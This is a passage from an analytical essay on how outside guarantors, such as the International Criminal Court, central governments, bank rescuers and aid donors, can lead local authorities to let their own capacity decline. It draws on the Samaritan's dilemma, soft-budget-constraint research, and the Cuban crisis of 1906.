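After this judgment, a government that wants the court to take a case does not have to be unable to prosecute, or even claim to be. It can decline to open an investigation, or close one and send the suspect to The Hague. An audit of its national courts would be irrelevant, because the trigger no longer depends on what they could have done. Claiming inability may still help the government's public image, since it probably looks better saying that it cannot prosecute than admitting that it would rather leave the work to others.

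Katanga's lawyers had warned that if states could hand over cases whenever they liked, nothing would encourage them to hold trials at home, and the court would use up its resources on cases that others could easily have prosecuted. The appeal judges accepted that states have a duty to prosecute international crimes, but suggested that a state might fulfil it by handing over the case. They also noted that the court may decline a case that a state hands over. Their main answer was that the court cannot order a state to open an investigation, so refusing such cases would mostly let suspects go free. They thought it pure speculation that a state which had done nothing would start work because the court had turned the case away.

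That answer is convincing for a crime that a state has already ignored, but less convincing about what states will do next. A government deciding whether to train war crimes prosecutors might spend more if it expected the court to refuse its cases, even if no refusal ever led to a trial. The court's discretion to decline cases could create some of that pressure, but only if governments believe the court will use it. The court has also tried to help national courts build capacity, which addresses the problem without turning victims away.

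### When governments invite the court

Bocchese compared seven cases to find which conditions lead a government to invite international prosecutors into its own war. Uganda, Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali referred situations in their own countries to the International Criminal Court. Côte d'Ivoire, Ukraine and Palestine used Article 12(3) of the Rome Statute, which lets a state that has not joined the court accept its jurisdiction by declaration.

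Bocchese argues that governments invite the court when they cannot win the war and do not want to settle, because criminal charges make it harder for outsiders to push the rebels into a coalition government. All seven fell into this group. A government that can win and wants to fight does not need the court, while one that cannot win and is ready to talk will share power with the rebels. Bocchese judges whether the army can win from the balance of forces, the rebels' way of fighting, the terrain and any foreign help the rebels receive, and infers whether the government would rather keep fighting than negotiate from its speeches, documents and behaviour.

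Côte d'Ivoire is an example. Rebels took the northern half of the country in September 2002, and in January 2003 France pressed President Laurent Gbagbo into a power-sharing agreement. Gbagbo accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction less than three months later, while he was trying to stop ministers from the rebel side from taking their seats.

However, Bocchese chose the seven cases because their governments had invited the court. The study shows what these governments had in common, but not how often governments in the same position do something else, and Bocchese acknowledges that some do. Two of the cases also fit the argument only loosely. In Bocchese's account, Ukraine's government in 2014 gave up Crimea, kept its use of force against Russia to a minimum and turned to diplomacy and courts, which does not obviously show a preference for war. For the Central African Republic's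 referral in 2014, Bocchese documents that the state had lost control of its capital but offers almost no evidence that its leaders wanted to keep fighting.

A government whose army is too weak to defeat a rebel movement may still have courts that can try captured rebels. Bocchese's findings explain why a government might want outside prosecutors, but they don't show whether it told the truth about its courts.

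### Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali

The table uses Bocchese's figures for the self-referrals in which the government had a clear opponent.

| Referral | Government's army | Main opponents | What kept the government from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, December 2003 | 40,000 to 45,000 | LRA, about 1,500 | Hit-and-run tactics; Sudanese support |
| Congo, March 2004 | About 60,000, badly paid and equipped | Two large rebel movements of roughly 20,000 and 18,000, and many local militias | Weak army; guerrilla tactics; distance; foreign support for rebels |
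| Central African Republic, December 2004 | About 2,550 | The exiled former president and his allies | Weak army; terrain; foreign fighters |
| Mali, July 2012 | About 7,350 | Tuareg separatists and Islamist groups | Weak army; distance; foreign support for rebels |

Congo had the most believable claim to be unable. Its government hardly controlled the east of the country, and its soldiers often went without pay or food. International peacekeepers later arrested several warlords whom Congolese forces could not reach. But President Joseph Kabila also had a motive for involving the court. A foreign-sponsored agreement obliged him to share power with the leaders of the two large rebel movements, and Bocchese argues that he saw the court as a way to turn them into criminals. That motive is compatible with Congo's inability.

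In the Central African Republic, a claim of inability quickly brought the government a political benefit. François Bozizé had seized power in March 2003 from President Ange-Félix Patassé, who went into exile. By Bocchese's account, the country's highest functioning court certified on 16 December 2004 that its judges could not investigate Patassé or his Congolese ally Jean-Pierre Bemba, because neither man was within reach. The government referred the situation to the international court two days later. On 4 January 2005 Bozizé barred Patassé from the coming presidential election on the ground that he was facing prosecution. The finding of inability may well have been correct, since the country could not put an absent man on trial, but it also suited Bozizé. The international court never charged Patassé, who died in 2011. It did try Bemba, by then an opposition leader in Congo, and acquitted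 him on appeal in 2018.

The same country's second referral looks much more like an honest request for help. Catherine Samba-Panza, the interim president who made it in May 2014, was a former mayor without a party who was trying to govern between two warring sides. The mainly Muslim Séléka rebels had taken the capital the year before, and militias known as anti-Balaka had formed to fight them. Massacres continued that month despite French and African peacekeepers. Samba-Panza asked the court to investigate crimes since August 2012, and it has since tried men from both sides. It convicted two anti-Balaka leaders in July 2025, and *ICC to issue war crimes verdict against C.Africa rebel leader* (2026) reported that it would rule in September 2026 on Mahamat Said Abdel Kani, a former Séléka commander accused of torture.

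Mali fits Bocchese's theory best. Soldiers overthrew its president in March 2012, complaining that he had fought a Tuareg rebellion half-heartedly, and the interim president who took office in April promised "total war". By July, the government had lost the north and its army had been running out of ammunition. That month it asked the International Criminal Court to look at crimes by "various armed groups". Menon (2016), in *Self-Referring to the International Criminal Court*, reads that phrase as a sign that the government had decided who the criminals were before anyone had investigated. Mali then used the same language to win support for foreign troops, and French forces joined the war in January 2013.

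### Whether a referral puts the government at risk

The legal scholar William Schabas has criticized self-referral on legal grounds, calling it an invention of the prosecutor's office that the statute's drafters never contemplated. Darryl Robinson rejected that account in *The Controversies over Territorial State Referrals* (2011), arguing that neither the wording of Article 14 nor the negotiations rule out such referrals. The Katanga judges quoted a similar argument by Claus Kress, who wrote in 2004 that a state should be free to choose international trial as "a second option against impunity". In *Self-referrals before the International Criminal Court* (2010), Payam Akhavan asks whether states are "the villains or the victims of atrocities". A government facing a group like the LRA may need help against real criminals.

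These defences hold even if the referring government is selfish, because Museveni's motives did not make Ongwen any less guilty. But Sarah Nouwen and Wouter Werner, in *Doing Justice to the Political* (2010), object to who escapes prosecution. As Menon summarises their argument, Uganda used its referral as part of a military strategy and a campaign for international respect, when it could not expect to win a war to make Sudan abandon the LRA. Naming the rebels as international criminals made the army's campaign look legitimate and drew attention away from the army's own abuses.

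The defenders reply that a government cannot refer only its enemies. A referral covers the whole situation, whatever names appear in the letter, so a president who invites the prosecutor in also risks a warrant. If that risk is large enough, only governments with little to hide will refer themselves, which would largely prevent false or self-serving claims.

The risk to self-referring governments has so far been small. Menon found in 2016 that the prosecutor had never investigated the government of a self-referring state, only members of rebel groups. Kersten reported in 2017 that every investigation following a self-referral had targeted only the government's adversaries. The same has been true in Palestine, which referred itself in 2018. In November 2024 the court issued warrants for two Israeli leaders and a commander of Hamas, a rival of the Palestinian government that made the referral.

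Kersten attributes this record to investigators' dependence on the referring state. They need it to let them in, take them to crime scenes and make arrests, and they would lose that help if they charged its ministers. A government that understands this can protect itself by cooperating. Senior staff in the prosecutor's office have argued that pursuing both sides would often paralyse their work, and that charging rebels alone is better than charging nobody.

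Another possible explanation is that the rebels committed the worse crimes. Menon allows for this, and in Uganda the court could not consider crimes committed before July 2002, which also excluded much of what the army had done. But the government's policy of keeping people in camps continued after that date, and remarks by the prosecutor's own staff suggest that the gravity of the crimes was not the only consideration. If gravity alone explained the prosecutions, one would also expect at least one referring government to have been the worse offender.

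Gbagbo accepted the court's jurisdiction in 2003 to use it against rebels, but he eventually faced charges there himself. In 2011, after he had lost an election and a short war, his successor's government sent him to The Hague. The court acquitted him in 2019. He had made a declaration, not a self-referral, but with either, inviting the prosecutor may be safe for a president only while he stays in power.

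## Letting capacity decline because someone else will step in

When neglect has left a community unable to cope, local officials can truthfully tell the guarantor so. The decisions that led to the failure may have been made ten years earlier, in budgets that nobody outside the district read.

### What a guarantee does to the value of upkeep

Suppose a town has a 50 per cent chance of a flood that would cost it 100. Maintaining the levees costs 10 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by 40, from 50 to 10, so a town that bears its own losses should pay for the upkeep.

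Now a guarantor promises to cover a share s of any loss. The town then keeps only 40(1 − s) of the saving from upkeep. Once s exceeds 75 per cent, this is less than the 10 that upkeep costs, so the town stops paying for it.

| Share the guarantor covers | Does the town maintain the levees? | Town's expected cost | Guarantor's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
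| 50% | Yes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 70% | Yes | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| 80% | No | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 100% | No | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the guarantor's share of flood losses from 70 to 80 per cent saves the town 3 and costs the guarantor 33, because the town stops maintaining its levees. The guarantor's average bill is then 40. An estimate based on past floods, when the town maintained the levees, would have put it at 8.

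The 75 per cent threshold applies if whoever sets the budget cares about all of the town's losses. A mayor who will probably have left office before the flood might count only 40 per cent of them, while counting the full upkeep cost of 10 in this year's budget. With no guarantor, upkeep is worth 16 to this mayor, who pays for it. If a guarantor covers more than 37.5 per cent of the loss, upkeep is worth less than 10 to the mayor, who stops paying. A mayor who counted only a fifth of the losses would neglect the levees even with no guarantor, so a crumbling levee does not prove that anybody was relying on rescue.

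There are also some losses that no guarantor can make good. If deaths and ruined lives make up 40 of the 100, a guarantor that pays for everything else still covers only 60 per cent, and upkeep remains worth 16 to a town that counts all its losses. Residents therefore have a reason to maintain their defences even under a generous guarantee, although they may not be the ones who decide whether to do so.

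### The Samaritan's dilemma

The guarantor may foresee this and still be unable to stop it. The economist James Buchanan described that predicament in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* republished in 2025. Buchanan's Samaritan wants to help someone in need but also wants that person to make an effort. The payoffs below come from Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. Each cell lists the Samaritan's ranking first and the recipient's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

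| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, since 4 is better than 2 and 3 is better than 1. A recipient who is sure of help does better by working less. The two end up in the top right-hand cell, although the Samaritan would rather be in the top left.

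Refusing help would change the recipient's behaviour, because someone who expects nothing would rather work than not. But the Samaritan would then get 2 instead of the 3 it had before. Refusal is worthwhile only if the recipient keeps working once help resumes, which would give the Samaritan 4. In an essay for ProMarket, the economist Alain Marciano explains that Buchanan thought this took "strategic courage", a willingness to suffer now for a better relationship later, and believed modern people had mostly lost it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows formally that the more altruistic the Samaritan is, the less likely it is to have such courage. A guarantor that cares deeply about the population is therefore poorly placed to threaten to abandon it.

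Buchanan also described a passive version of the game, which is closer to a failure-triggered guarantee. In this version, the Samaritan prefers to help only if the recipient is not working. Sescon points out that the game has two stable outcomes. Either the recipient works and gets no help, or the recipient does not work and gets help. Whoever can commit first chooses the outcome. Under a failure-triggered guarantee, that is usually the local government, because levees need upkeep years before a flood and the guarantor decides whether to help only after the flood has begun.

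Buchanan's model fits governments badly in one respect, because its recipient is a single person who decides not to work and then goes hungry. When a mayor skips the upkeep, the town's residents lose their homes. Refusing to help would mostly hurt people who had no part in the decision, which makes a threat of refusal harder to believe, whether or not neglectful leaders forfeit help.

### Why a guarantor cannot credibly promise to stay away

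In public finance, the recipient's side of the problem is called a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in 1979 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, whose managers overspent because they expected the government to rescue them. Economists later applied it to towns and regions that expect a central government to cover their deficits. *Inefficiencies in the Financing of Finnish County Governments* (Kortelainen and Lapointe, 2019) reviews that work.

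In a simple two-stage game by Robert Inman, a local government first decides whether to run a deficit it cannot fund. The central government then decides whether to pay or to accept a default. Either choice leaves the central government worse off, and it will pay whenever a default would be worse. A local government that prefers to run a deficit, and knows the central government would pay, will run one.

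The flood example has the same structure. Suppose the guarantor would have to spend 80 to rebuild the town, but would lose 120 through refugees, disease and lost elections if it left the town in ruins. Before the flood, the guarantor wants the town to believe that no money is coming, so that the town maintains its levees. After the flood, that belief no longer helps the guarantor, and refusing to pay would leave it 40 worse off than paying. The town's leaders can work this out in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out.

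Kortelainen and Lapointe borrow an analogy from Rodden, Eskeland and Litvack about a private fire company that sells memberships and says it will put out fires only for members. Nobody believes this, because a fire in a non-member's house could spread to the neighbours and firefighters don't want to let people burn. Households therefore skip the fee, and the company puts out their fires anyway.

A guarantor could try to build a reputation for refusing help by turning down one town as a warning to others. But the first refusal would do serious harm, and the benefits would come later, possibly under a different government. An ordinary central government can at least announce a no-bailout rule and try to keep to it, whereas a guarantor under a failure-triggered guarantee has publicly promised to step in. Refusing would break that promise to the population as well as cause a disaster.

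Larger localities may be even harder to refuse. *Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin, 1997) models localities that underprovide a service so that the central government will take it over. Its simulations suggested that larger localities can gain more from this because their failures hurt more outsiders. But Kortelainen and Lapointe report that von Hagen and colleagues, in four case studies, found that size did not explain who was rescued. Political favouritism mattered, as did national rules requiring the same public services everywhere. A guarantor that promises every community a minimum level of protection has adopted a similar rule.

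Expectations of a bailout make a town's budget constraint soft. A bailout alone does not show that the constraint was soft, since a well-run town can be unlucky. Expectations can also do damage without a bailout. For example, a central government that fears the embarrassment of a rescue may give towns too much money beforehand.

### Four routes to decline

Skipping upkeep to save money, as in the levee example, is only one way for capacity to decline under a guarantee.

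A local government can also let a service decline without cutting total spending, by moving money elsewhere. Kortelainen and Lapointe cite work by Vigneault and by Bordignon on local governments that spend on low-priority projects, such as favours to particular districts, because they expect the central government to pay for essentials like schools. These governments have reason to underfund essentials in particular, because the central government will find those shortfalls hardest to ignore. An auditor who checked only the size of the budget would not detect the shift.

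Skills can decline through disuse even when no one saves money by it, and perhaps without anyone deciding to let them decline. If foreign judges hear every war crimes case, local judges never learn how to protect witnesses or weigh evidence from a mass grave, and officials have less reason each year to bring a case at home. (People who hand a task over to AI may lose the skill in much the same way.) Uganda never had these skills to lose, but its slow trial of Thomas Kwoyelo shows how much courts have to learn when they first take up such work. Money alone cannot quickly repair this decline, because people learn much of the work by doing it.

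Finally, some rulers keep institutions weak because strong ones threaten them. The political scientist Joel Migdal argued in *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988) that leaders who fear being overthrown may undermine their own agencies, moving capable officials around and appointing loyal ones so that no agency becomes a rival centre of power. William Reno's *Warlord Politics and African States* (1998) describes rulers in Sierra Leone, Zaire and elsewhere who let the state bureaucracy decay and governed through private deals with strongmen and foreign firms. Such a ruler would weaken the army even without a guarantor, but a guarantee makes the weakness less dangerous. Foreign troops can hold off rebels and, unlike a strong national army, are unlikely to install one of the ruler's generals as president.

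These routes should lead to different outcomes if the guarantor withdraws. A town that was only saving on upkeep should start paying for it again, and a government that had moved money out of health should move some back. Where people have lost skills, spending may recover years before performance does. A ruler who fears a competent army will still not want one. Withdrawing help is therefore a reasonable remedy for some kinds of neglect and nearly useless against others, and the guarantor may not know which kind it faces because the institutions look equally weak in each case.

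### Swedish and Dutch municipalities

Until 1993, Swedish municipalities could apply every year for central grants to cover their deficits. Debt can cause a bailout as well as result from one, so comparing the debts of municipalities that did and didn't get grants would prove little. In *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003) instead estimated each municipality's expectation of a bailout from its own past bailouts and those of other municipalities. Their data covered 286 local governments and 1,697 bailouts between 1974 and 1992. When expectations were based on a municipality's own past bailouts, one that was certain of a bailout carried 6 to 10 per cent more debt than one that expected none. The effect was about four times as large when expectations were based on its neighbours' bailouts.

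In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) included the central government's commitment problem in the analysis and used 1,408 discretionary transfers from 1979 to 1992 to estimate how local governments responded. On average, a local government raised its debt by an estimated 20 per cent or more when its budget constraint went from hard to soft. The increase was equal to about 3.5 per cent of total personal income.

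Shared local shocks could explain some of the apparent effect of neighbours' bailouts. If a large employer closes, several nearby municipalities may run up debts and receive grants at the same time, so each would seem to be responding to the others' rescue. Debt is also an imperfect sign of neglect. Dietrichson and Ellegård (2012), who studied a later Swedish programme in *Assist or desist?*, rejected it as a measure partly because municipalities had accounted for debt differently before 1998, and partly because borrowing for a good investment can be sound management. The earlier results are good evidence that local governments respond to the prospect of rescue, but debt figures cannot show whether schools or care homes got worse.

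Dietrichson and Ellegård's results suggest that a rescue need not weaken financial discipline. Between 2000 and 2002 the Swedish government gave extra money to 36 of the 59 municipalities that applied for it, on average about 4 per cent of their annual costs. To get the full amount, a municipality had to make agreed cuts and balance its budget. The researchers compared each recipient over the next decade with a group of municipalities outside the programme, weighted so that their combined costs had closely matched its own beforehand. The recipients had lower costs on average and larger surpluses in most years. About a third of them accounted for the cost reductions, and only two seem to have let costs rise.

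Dietrichson and Ellegård repeated the comparison without neighbouring municipalities, because the programme might have influenced those too. The improvement was then no longer statistically significant, but the synthetic twins were also much worse matches. None of the estimates showed that the programme had made the rescued municipalities less disciplined.

Dutch law explicitly commits the central government to bailing out any local government that cannot balance its books, which should make the budget constraint as soft as possible. Yet Allers and Merkus's *Soft budget constraint but no moral hazard?* (2013) reports that few apply and that those that do receive modest sums. The paper tested whether voters punish local politicians for financial mismanagement and found no evidence that they do, so a likelier explanation is the supervision that comes with the money. Kortelainen and Lapointe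 describe how a rescued municipality temporarily comes under an inspector appointed by the central government and loses its autonomy. In terms of the levee example, the guarantor reimburses the financial loss but imposes a loss of autonomy that only the local government bears.

Bordignon and Turati found that Italian regions' expectations of a bailout from the central government affected how much they spent on health care. Their evidence comes from the budget limits that came with Italy's entry into Europe's monetary union in the 1990s, which made bailouts less likely for reasons unrelated to any one region's hospitals.

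### German banks

Bank regulators, like those who oversee local governments, can't easily tell whether trouble comes from bad luck or bad behaviour. Researchers can use German records to see which banks got into difficulty and which received help. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses all the capital injections and distressed exits in German banking from 1995 to 2006.

The study used regional politics as a factor that made a rescue more likely without making the bank itself riskier. One equation estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble, and a second showed that banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of a bailout, roughly the difference between a bank well below the average and one well above it, raised the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

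The method fails if regional politics also affects how banks lend, for example because local politicians press a savings bank to finance their projects. It also assumes that every bank that got a bailout would have closed without one. A separate study, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, avoids the first problem. It finds that German savings banks took less risk after they lost their public guarantees. The evidence for moral hazard is stronger because it comes from two different methods.

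*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), an earlier version of the first study, covered 3,517 banks and also examined what regulators did short of a rescue. Warnings had no effect on the extra risk banks took because they expected a bailout. Action aimed directly at a bank's managers reduced that risk, and penalties reduced it less. This fits the case of the mayor who counts only part of the town's losses, since the threat of a loss to the institution does little to discourage risk if the people running it expect to be spared.

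### Health aid and domestic health budgets

Health aid can show whether governments move their own money elsewhere when an outsider pays. The main estimate in an influential 2010 *Lancet* analysis by Chunling Lu, Christopher Murray and colleagues was that for every dollar of health aid given to a government, the finance ministry cut domestic health funding by between 43 cents and $1.14 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is there a flypaper effect for public health-based foreign aid?*, 2010). The effect of a dollar of aid on total health spending therefore ranges from a 57-cent increase to a 14-cent decrease.

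David Roodman, then at the Center for Global Development, doubted that the study had shown aid to be the cause. Governments may attract more aid because they spend little on health, and something else, such as a war, might change both aid and spending. Lu and colleagues had tried to separate cause from effect by using earlier values of the variables as instruments, meaning stand-ins for changes in aid that have no other connection with domestic spending. Roodman questioned whether earlier values met that condition, since whatever made a government spend little on health five years ago may still affect its spending today.

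The dispute that followed reflects poorly on the field. The institute that produced the estimates did not share its data and code until January 2012, almost two years after Roodman first raised his concerns, according to his account in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). That May, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid of Stanford University argued in a published reanalysis that the findings were unstable and driven by a few outliers. On the Center for Global Development blog, Roodman advised trusting neither side, though he thought the original study was better. Batniji and Bendavid later retracted their paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Authors retract PLoS Medicine foreign health aid paper*.

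Later research has continued to find displacement, though some researchers still doubt the methods. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, published in May 2026, found that health aid paid through government budgets was associated with lower domestic government health spending relative to the size of the economy. Households' own payments were also lower by that measure, so patients seem to have benefited somewhat. But Patenaude (2019), in *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment*, criticized much of the earlier research for handling two-way causation poorly. Alraeesi, Alsawalqa and Khan (2026), in *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments*, point to the related problem that financing tends to go where the burden of disease is heaviest.

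Some governments probably cut their own health spending when aid arrives, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much. This displacement isn't necessarily neglect. A finance minister who sees donors paying for HIV drugs and moves the government's money to primary schools may be making good use of both. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013) notes that displacement need not happen everywhere and that researchers have linked health aid to substantial improvements in people's health. But if the donor leaves and the minister cannot take the money back from the schools, the drugs may go unfunded.

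Research from before the recent aid cuts gave reason to worry about this. Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues, in *How does domestic HIV/AIDS financing respond to declines in development assistance*, summarised earlier findings that domestic spending grows more slowly when aid rises and does not necessarily fill the gap when aid falls. If that is right, domestic money displaced by aid is hard to bring back. If it moved from clinics to schools, for example, teachers will depend on it by the time the aid stops and will resist losing it.

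The large aid cuts of 2025 are a harsh test of this idea. Some governments reacted quickly. Nigeria's parliament, for example, added about $200 million to that year's health budget after the United States suspended aid. Nigeria may have been relying on donors for services it could have funded itself, or the emergency may have forced it to give up something else it badly needed. Budgeting the money also doesn't guarantee working health services. Telling these explanations apart will take several years of data on what governments spent and what they cut to do so.

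### Aid and the quality of government

Deborah Bräutigam and Stephen Knack argued in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2004) that aid might also weaken the institutions a country would need to manage without it. African countries that received more aid had larger declines in the quality of their governance and in tax revenue as a share of the economy. One possible reason is that donors hire away good civil servants and run projects outside the ministries, which matches the loss of skill through disuse. Another is that a government with aid income has less need to build an honest tax service, which is closer to skipped upkeep.

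Rulers who prefer weak institutions may find aid useful too. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* extends Buchanan's model to aid that passes through large agencies and reaches many different people in the receiving country. One harm it describes is that this aid can reinforce a corrupt status quo. If officials profit from that status quo while other people suffer from the bad services, a donor's threat to stop paying would have little effect on those officials.

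However, the statistical evidence has not held up well. As with health aid, the causation may run the other way, since donors often send more aid to countries whose institutions are already failing. Sam Jones and Finn Tarp used newer data in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?* (2016) and found a small positive effect overall, which came mainly from steady aid aimed at governance. They measured political institutions, which overlap with but differ from the administrative quality and tax effort that Bräutigam and Knack studied. Aid may well have damaged particular ministries in some countries, but the claim now looks doubtful as a general rule.

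### When relying on a helper makes sense

Letting capacity decline is not always wasteful. A village doesn't need its own rescue helicopter if the province keeps one an hour away, and a country with two war crimes cases in a generation might sensibly send them to an international court. In the levee example, the loss occurs because nobody maintains the levees. If the guarantor could maintain them for 4, the town should let its maintenance crew go and leave the work to the guarantor, even though the town would then have no capacity of its own.

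Trying to eliminate reliance on rescue can do harm. Besfamille and Lockwood's *Bailouts in federations* models regional governments that can avoid needing a bailout by making a burdensome effort. If the centre never rescues anyone, regions may work too hard at avoiding failure and turn down investments that are worth the risk. A region might refuse to build a useful hospital because a cost overrun would ruin it.

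Dutch housing corporations, which own social housing, have a guarantee on most of their loans. *Bailout Clauses and the Price of Credit* (2017) estimates that the guarantee has cut their interest rates by about 0.72 percentage points, and that the annual saving is larger than the cost of defaults. It also found that the interest rate on a guaranteed loan did not depend on the borrower's finances, which suggests that the bank relied on the guarantee. The guarantee therefore removed one of the parties that might have noticed a corporation in decline.

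Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only if help replaces the recipient's effort. In his example, a farming family works four hours a day and still does not have enough to eat. Food that just covers the shortfall leaves their hours unchanged, but more food might cut them to two. If the family has spare land, a small tractor and some training could raise them to eight. In data on Philippine households, gifts and money from relatives were generally associated with fewer hours of work, but with longer hours among people who worked the most. By analogy, a guarantor that trains local judges is less likely to cause neglect than one that tries the cases itself, if the government wants competent judges.

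An attentive guarantor can leave a community better prepared than it would be without one. Private insurers sometimes inspect buildings, set safety standards or charge careless customers more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that such efforts can outweigh moral hazard, particularly where people were already taking too little care. This may apply to the mayor who ignored the levees even without a guarantor. But an insurer has to stay solvent and can refuse a bad risk, which the guarantor of a population usually can't do.

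Relying on a guarantor can leave a town worse off if the guarantor may not come. Suppose it promises to cover 90 per cent of the flood loss but has only a 60 per cent chance of coming, perhaps because of an election or another disaster elsewhere. It then covers 54 per cent on average, and upkeep is worth 18.4 to the town, well above its cost. A town that takes the promise at face value will neglect its levees anyway, and its expected cost will be 23 instead of 14.6. This neglect is a mistake for the town as well as a burden on others. Towns can easily make it if the guarantor has always come before, and a guarantor that covers many towns is most likely to fail them in the year when they all flood.

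Late help is also worth less than it looks. A guarantor can rebuild houses months after a flood, but it cannot undo a massacre. If most of the killing happens in the first week, the death toll depends mainly on whether there were police in the district that week. Foreign troops who need two months to deploy can prevent only a small part of the loss, whatever share of the cost their governments agreed to pay. Capacity is also slow to return. If a state lets its war crimes court close, reopening it when the foreign judges go home could bring years of delay, like those in Kwoyelo's trial.

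The population may not want the helper to step in. A Dutch municipality under supervision answers to a national government that its residents helped elect, and it expects to get its powers back. Residents of a country under foreign administration may have no vote over those who govern them and no date when the arrangement will end. They bear this loss of self-government in full, but a finance minister deciding whether to fund the courts or the police has little reason to consider it if the minister's party expects to do well under foreign administration.

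## Creating a vacuum of government to bring in the guarantor: Cuba in 1906

A party that expects to do well under foreign administration may go beyond neglecting the police and bring down its own government. Cuba's governing party completed the collapse of its government in September 1906, after the Americans had told Cuban leaders that they would take over if no settlement was reached. Few cases of a faction deliberately meeting a guarantor's condition for intervention are as well documented.

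### The election of 1905 and the August revolt

Tomás Estrada Palma, Cuba's first president, governed for about three years without joining a party. Charles Magoon, the American who later governed the island, wrote in *Annual Report of Charles E. Magoon, Provisional Governor of Cuba* (1908) that Palma then joined the Moderate party to get a reliable two-thirds majority in Congress, because a minority could otherwise stop all business by staying at home. The constitution required two-thirds of the members to attend the opening of every daily session, and no law compelled them to come.

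Palma also wanted a second term. The historian Louis A. Pérez Jr. explains in *Cuba Under the Platt Amendment* (1986) that so much depended on it because foreigners owned most of the economy, and for many veterans of the war of independence a government job was the only good one available. In 1905 the Moderates removed the Liberal mayors of 32 towns and dismissed Liberal employees down to teachers and street cleaners. About 150,000 of the 432,000 names on the electoral register were fictitious. The Liberals withdrew before the December election, and the Moderates won every office.

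On 16 August 1906 a Liberal congressman, Faustino Guerra, began a revolt in western Cuba. The government had about 3,000 rural guards scattered across the island. In a message to Congress, which the American diplomat Jacob Sleeper forwarded in *Chargé Sleeper to the Secretary of State*, Palma admitted he had never prepared for war and said he had preferred to spend on schools and public works. The treasury held millions in surplus. Pérez connects the government's military weakness to the American guarantee. In 1904 the American statesman Elihu Root had declared that revolution was impossible in Cuba because the United States would confront anyone who attempted it, and on that view Cuba did not need an army.

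The Moderates now expected American troops to defend the lawful government. The Liberals wanted new elections, which the Moderates were unlikely to hold fairly without outside supervision. The Liberals argued that electoral fraud had taken away the liberty the treaty was supposed to protect. According to a cable in Taranaki Daily News' *The Cuban Insurrection* (1906), the rebels offered to submit if half of Congress resigned and Cuba voted again, with Palma staying in office. They also knew that threatening foreign property would get Washington's attention, and on 4 September Sleeper passed on reports that they would start burning it unless there was a peace agreement by the 15th.

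### Requests for ships and soldiers

On 8 September Palma's secretary of state asked the American consul-general, Frank Steinhart, for two warships. According to the archive's summary of *Telegram from Frank Maximilian Steinhart to William Loeb* (1906), Palma meant to speak to Congress later and then ask for intervention, but wanted the request for ships kept secret. Four days later Palma asked for two or three thousand soldiers, warning that delay "may produce a massacre of citizens in Havana". *Telegram from Nelson P. Webster to William Loeb* (1906) relayed this warning to President Theodore Roosevelt's staff.

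On 13 September Sleeper asked Palma whether he could protect Americans in the capital. Palma replied that his troops could beat the rebels in the field but perhaps not control a riot in the city. Sleeper brought sailors ashore from an American cruiser, then sent them back on board when Washington objected.

Palma's confidence about the military situation is hard to reconcile with the message of 8 September, which said that government forces could not quell the rebellion. He may have been stressing whichever danger seemed most likely to bring troops. But he did not have to feign military inability. When American envoys arrived, they found that the government held only the coastal towns and provincial capitals, and that 10,000 rebels surrounded Havana.

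By 14 September Steinhart had sent his telegram warning of an "absence of legal power". Pérez reads it as a thinly veiled ultimatum, in which the government threatened to resign and block a quorum unless the United States sent troops. The telegram is less explicit. Steinhart mentioned no offer by the government to stay in office in return for help, and he expected Congress not to meet because nobody would be left to convene it. The telegram still put pressure on Roosevelt, because he received it along with repeated requests for troops.

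### Why Roosevelt's reluctance did not help

Roosevelt did not want to govern Cuba. The day before he announced his response, he complained in a letter to a friend, published by the document dealer Seth Kaller, that the Cubans might leave him "no alternative save to intervene" and so convince South Americans that the United States was hungry for land. *Under the Shadow of the Big Stick* (Vitor, 2009) adds that the costly fighting in the Philippines made him wary of another military commitment. The State Department told Havana that it would not consider intervening until the Cuban government had "exhausted every effort" to defeat the rebels and made this evident to the world.

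On 14 September Roosevelt wrote to Robert Bacon, the acting secretary of state, about "impending chaos", in a letter published by the Office of the Historian. He also wrote an open letter to Cuba's minister in Washington, *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Gonzalo de Quesada* (1906), warning that Cuban independence was in danger, citing the American right to intervene and announcing that Bacon and William Howard Taft, the secretary of war, would go to Havana. According to a newspaper summary, *Mr. Roosevelt Intervenes*, the United States would step in only if Cuba had fallen into a habit of insurrection and lacked the restraint needed for self-government.

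That warning could deter only people who feared American rule more than the alternative. Palma had long believed that Cuba would eventually join the United States, according to Pérez, and the Moderates were about to lose a war to the Liberals. Because Roosevelt refused to fight for Palma's government, the Moderates could not get American soldiers to keep them in power, but they could still get an American governor instead of a Liberal one.

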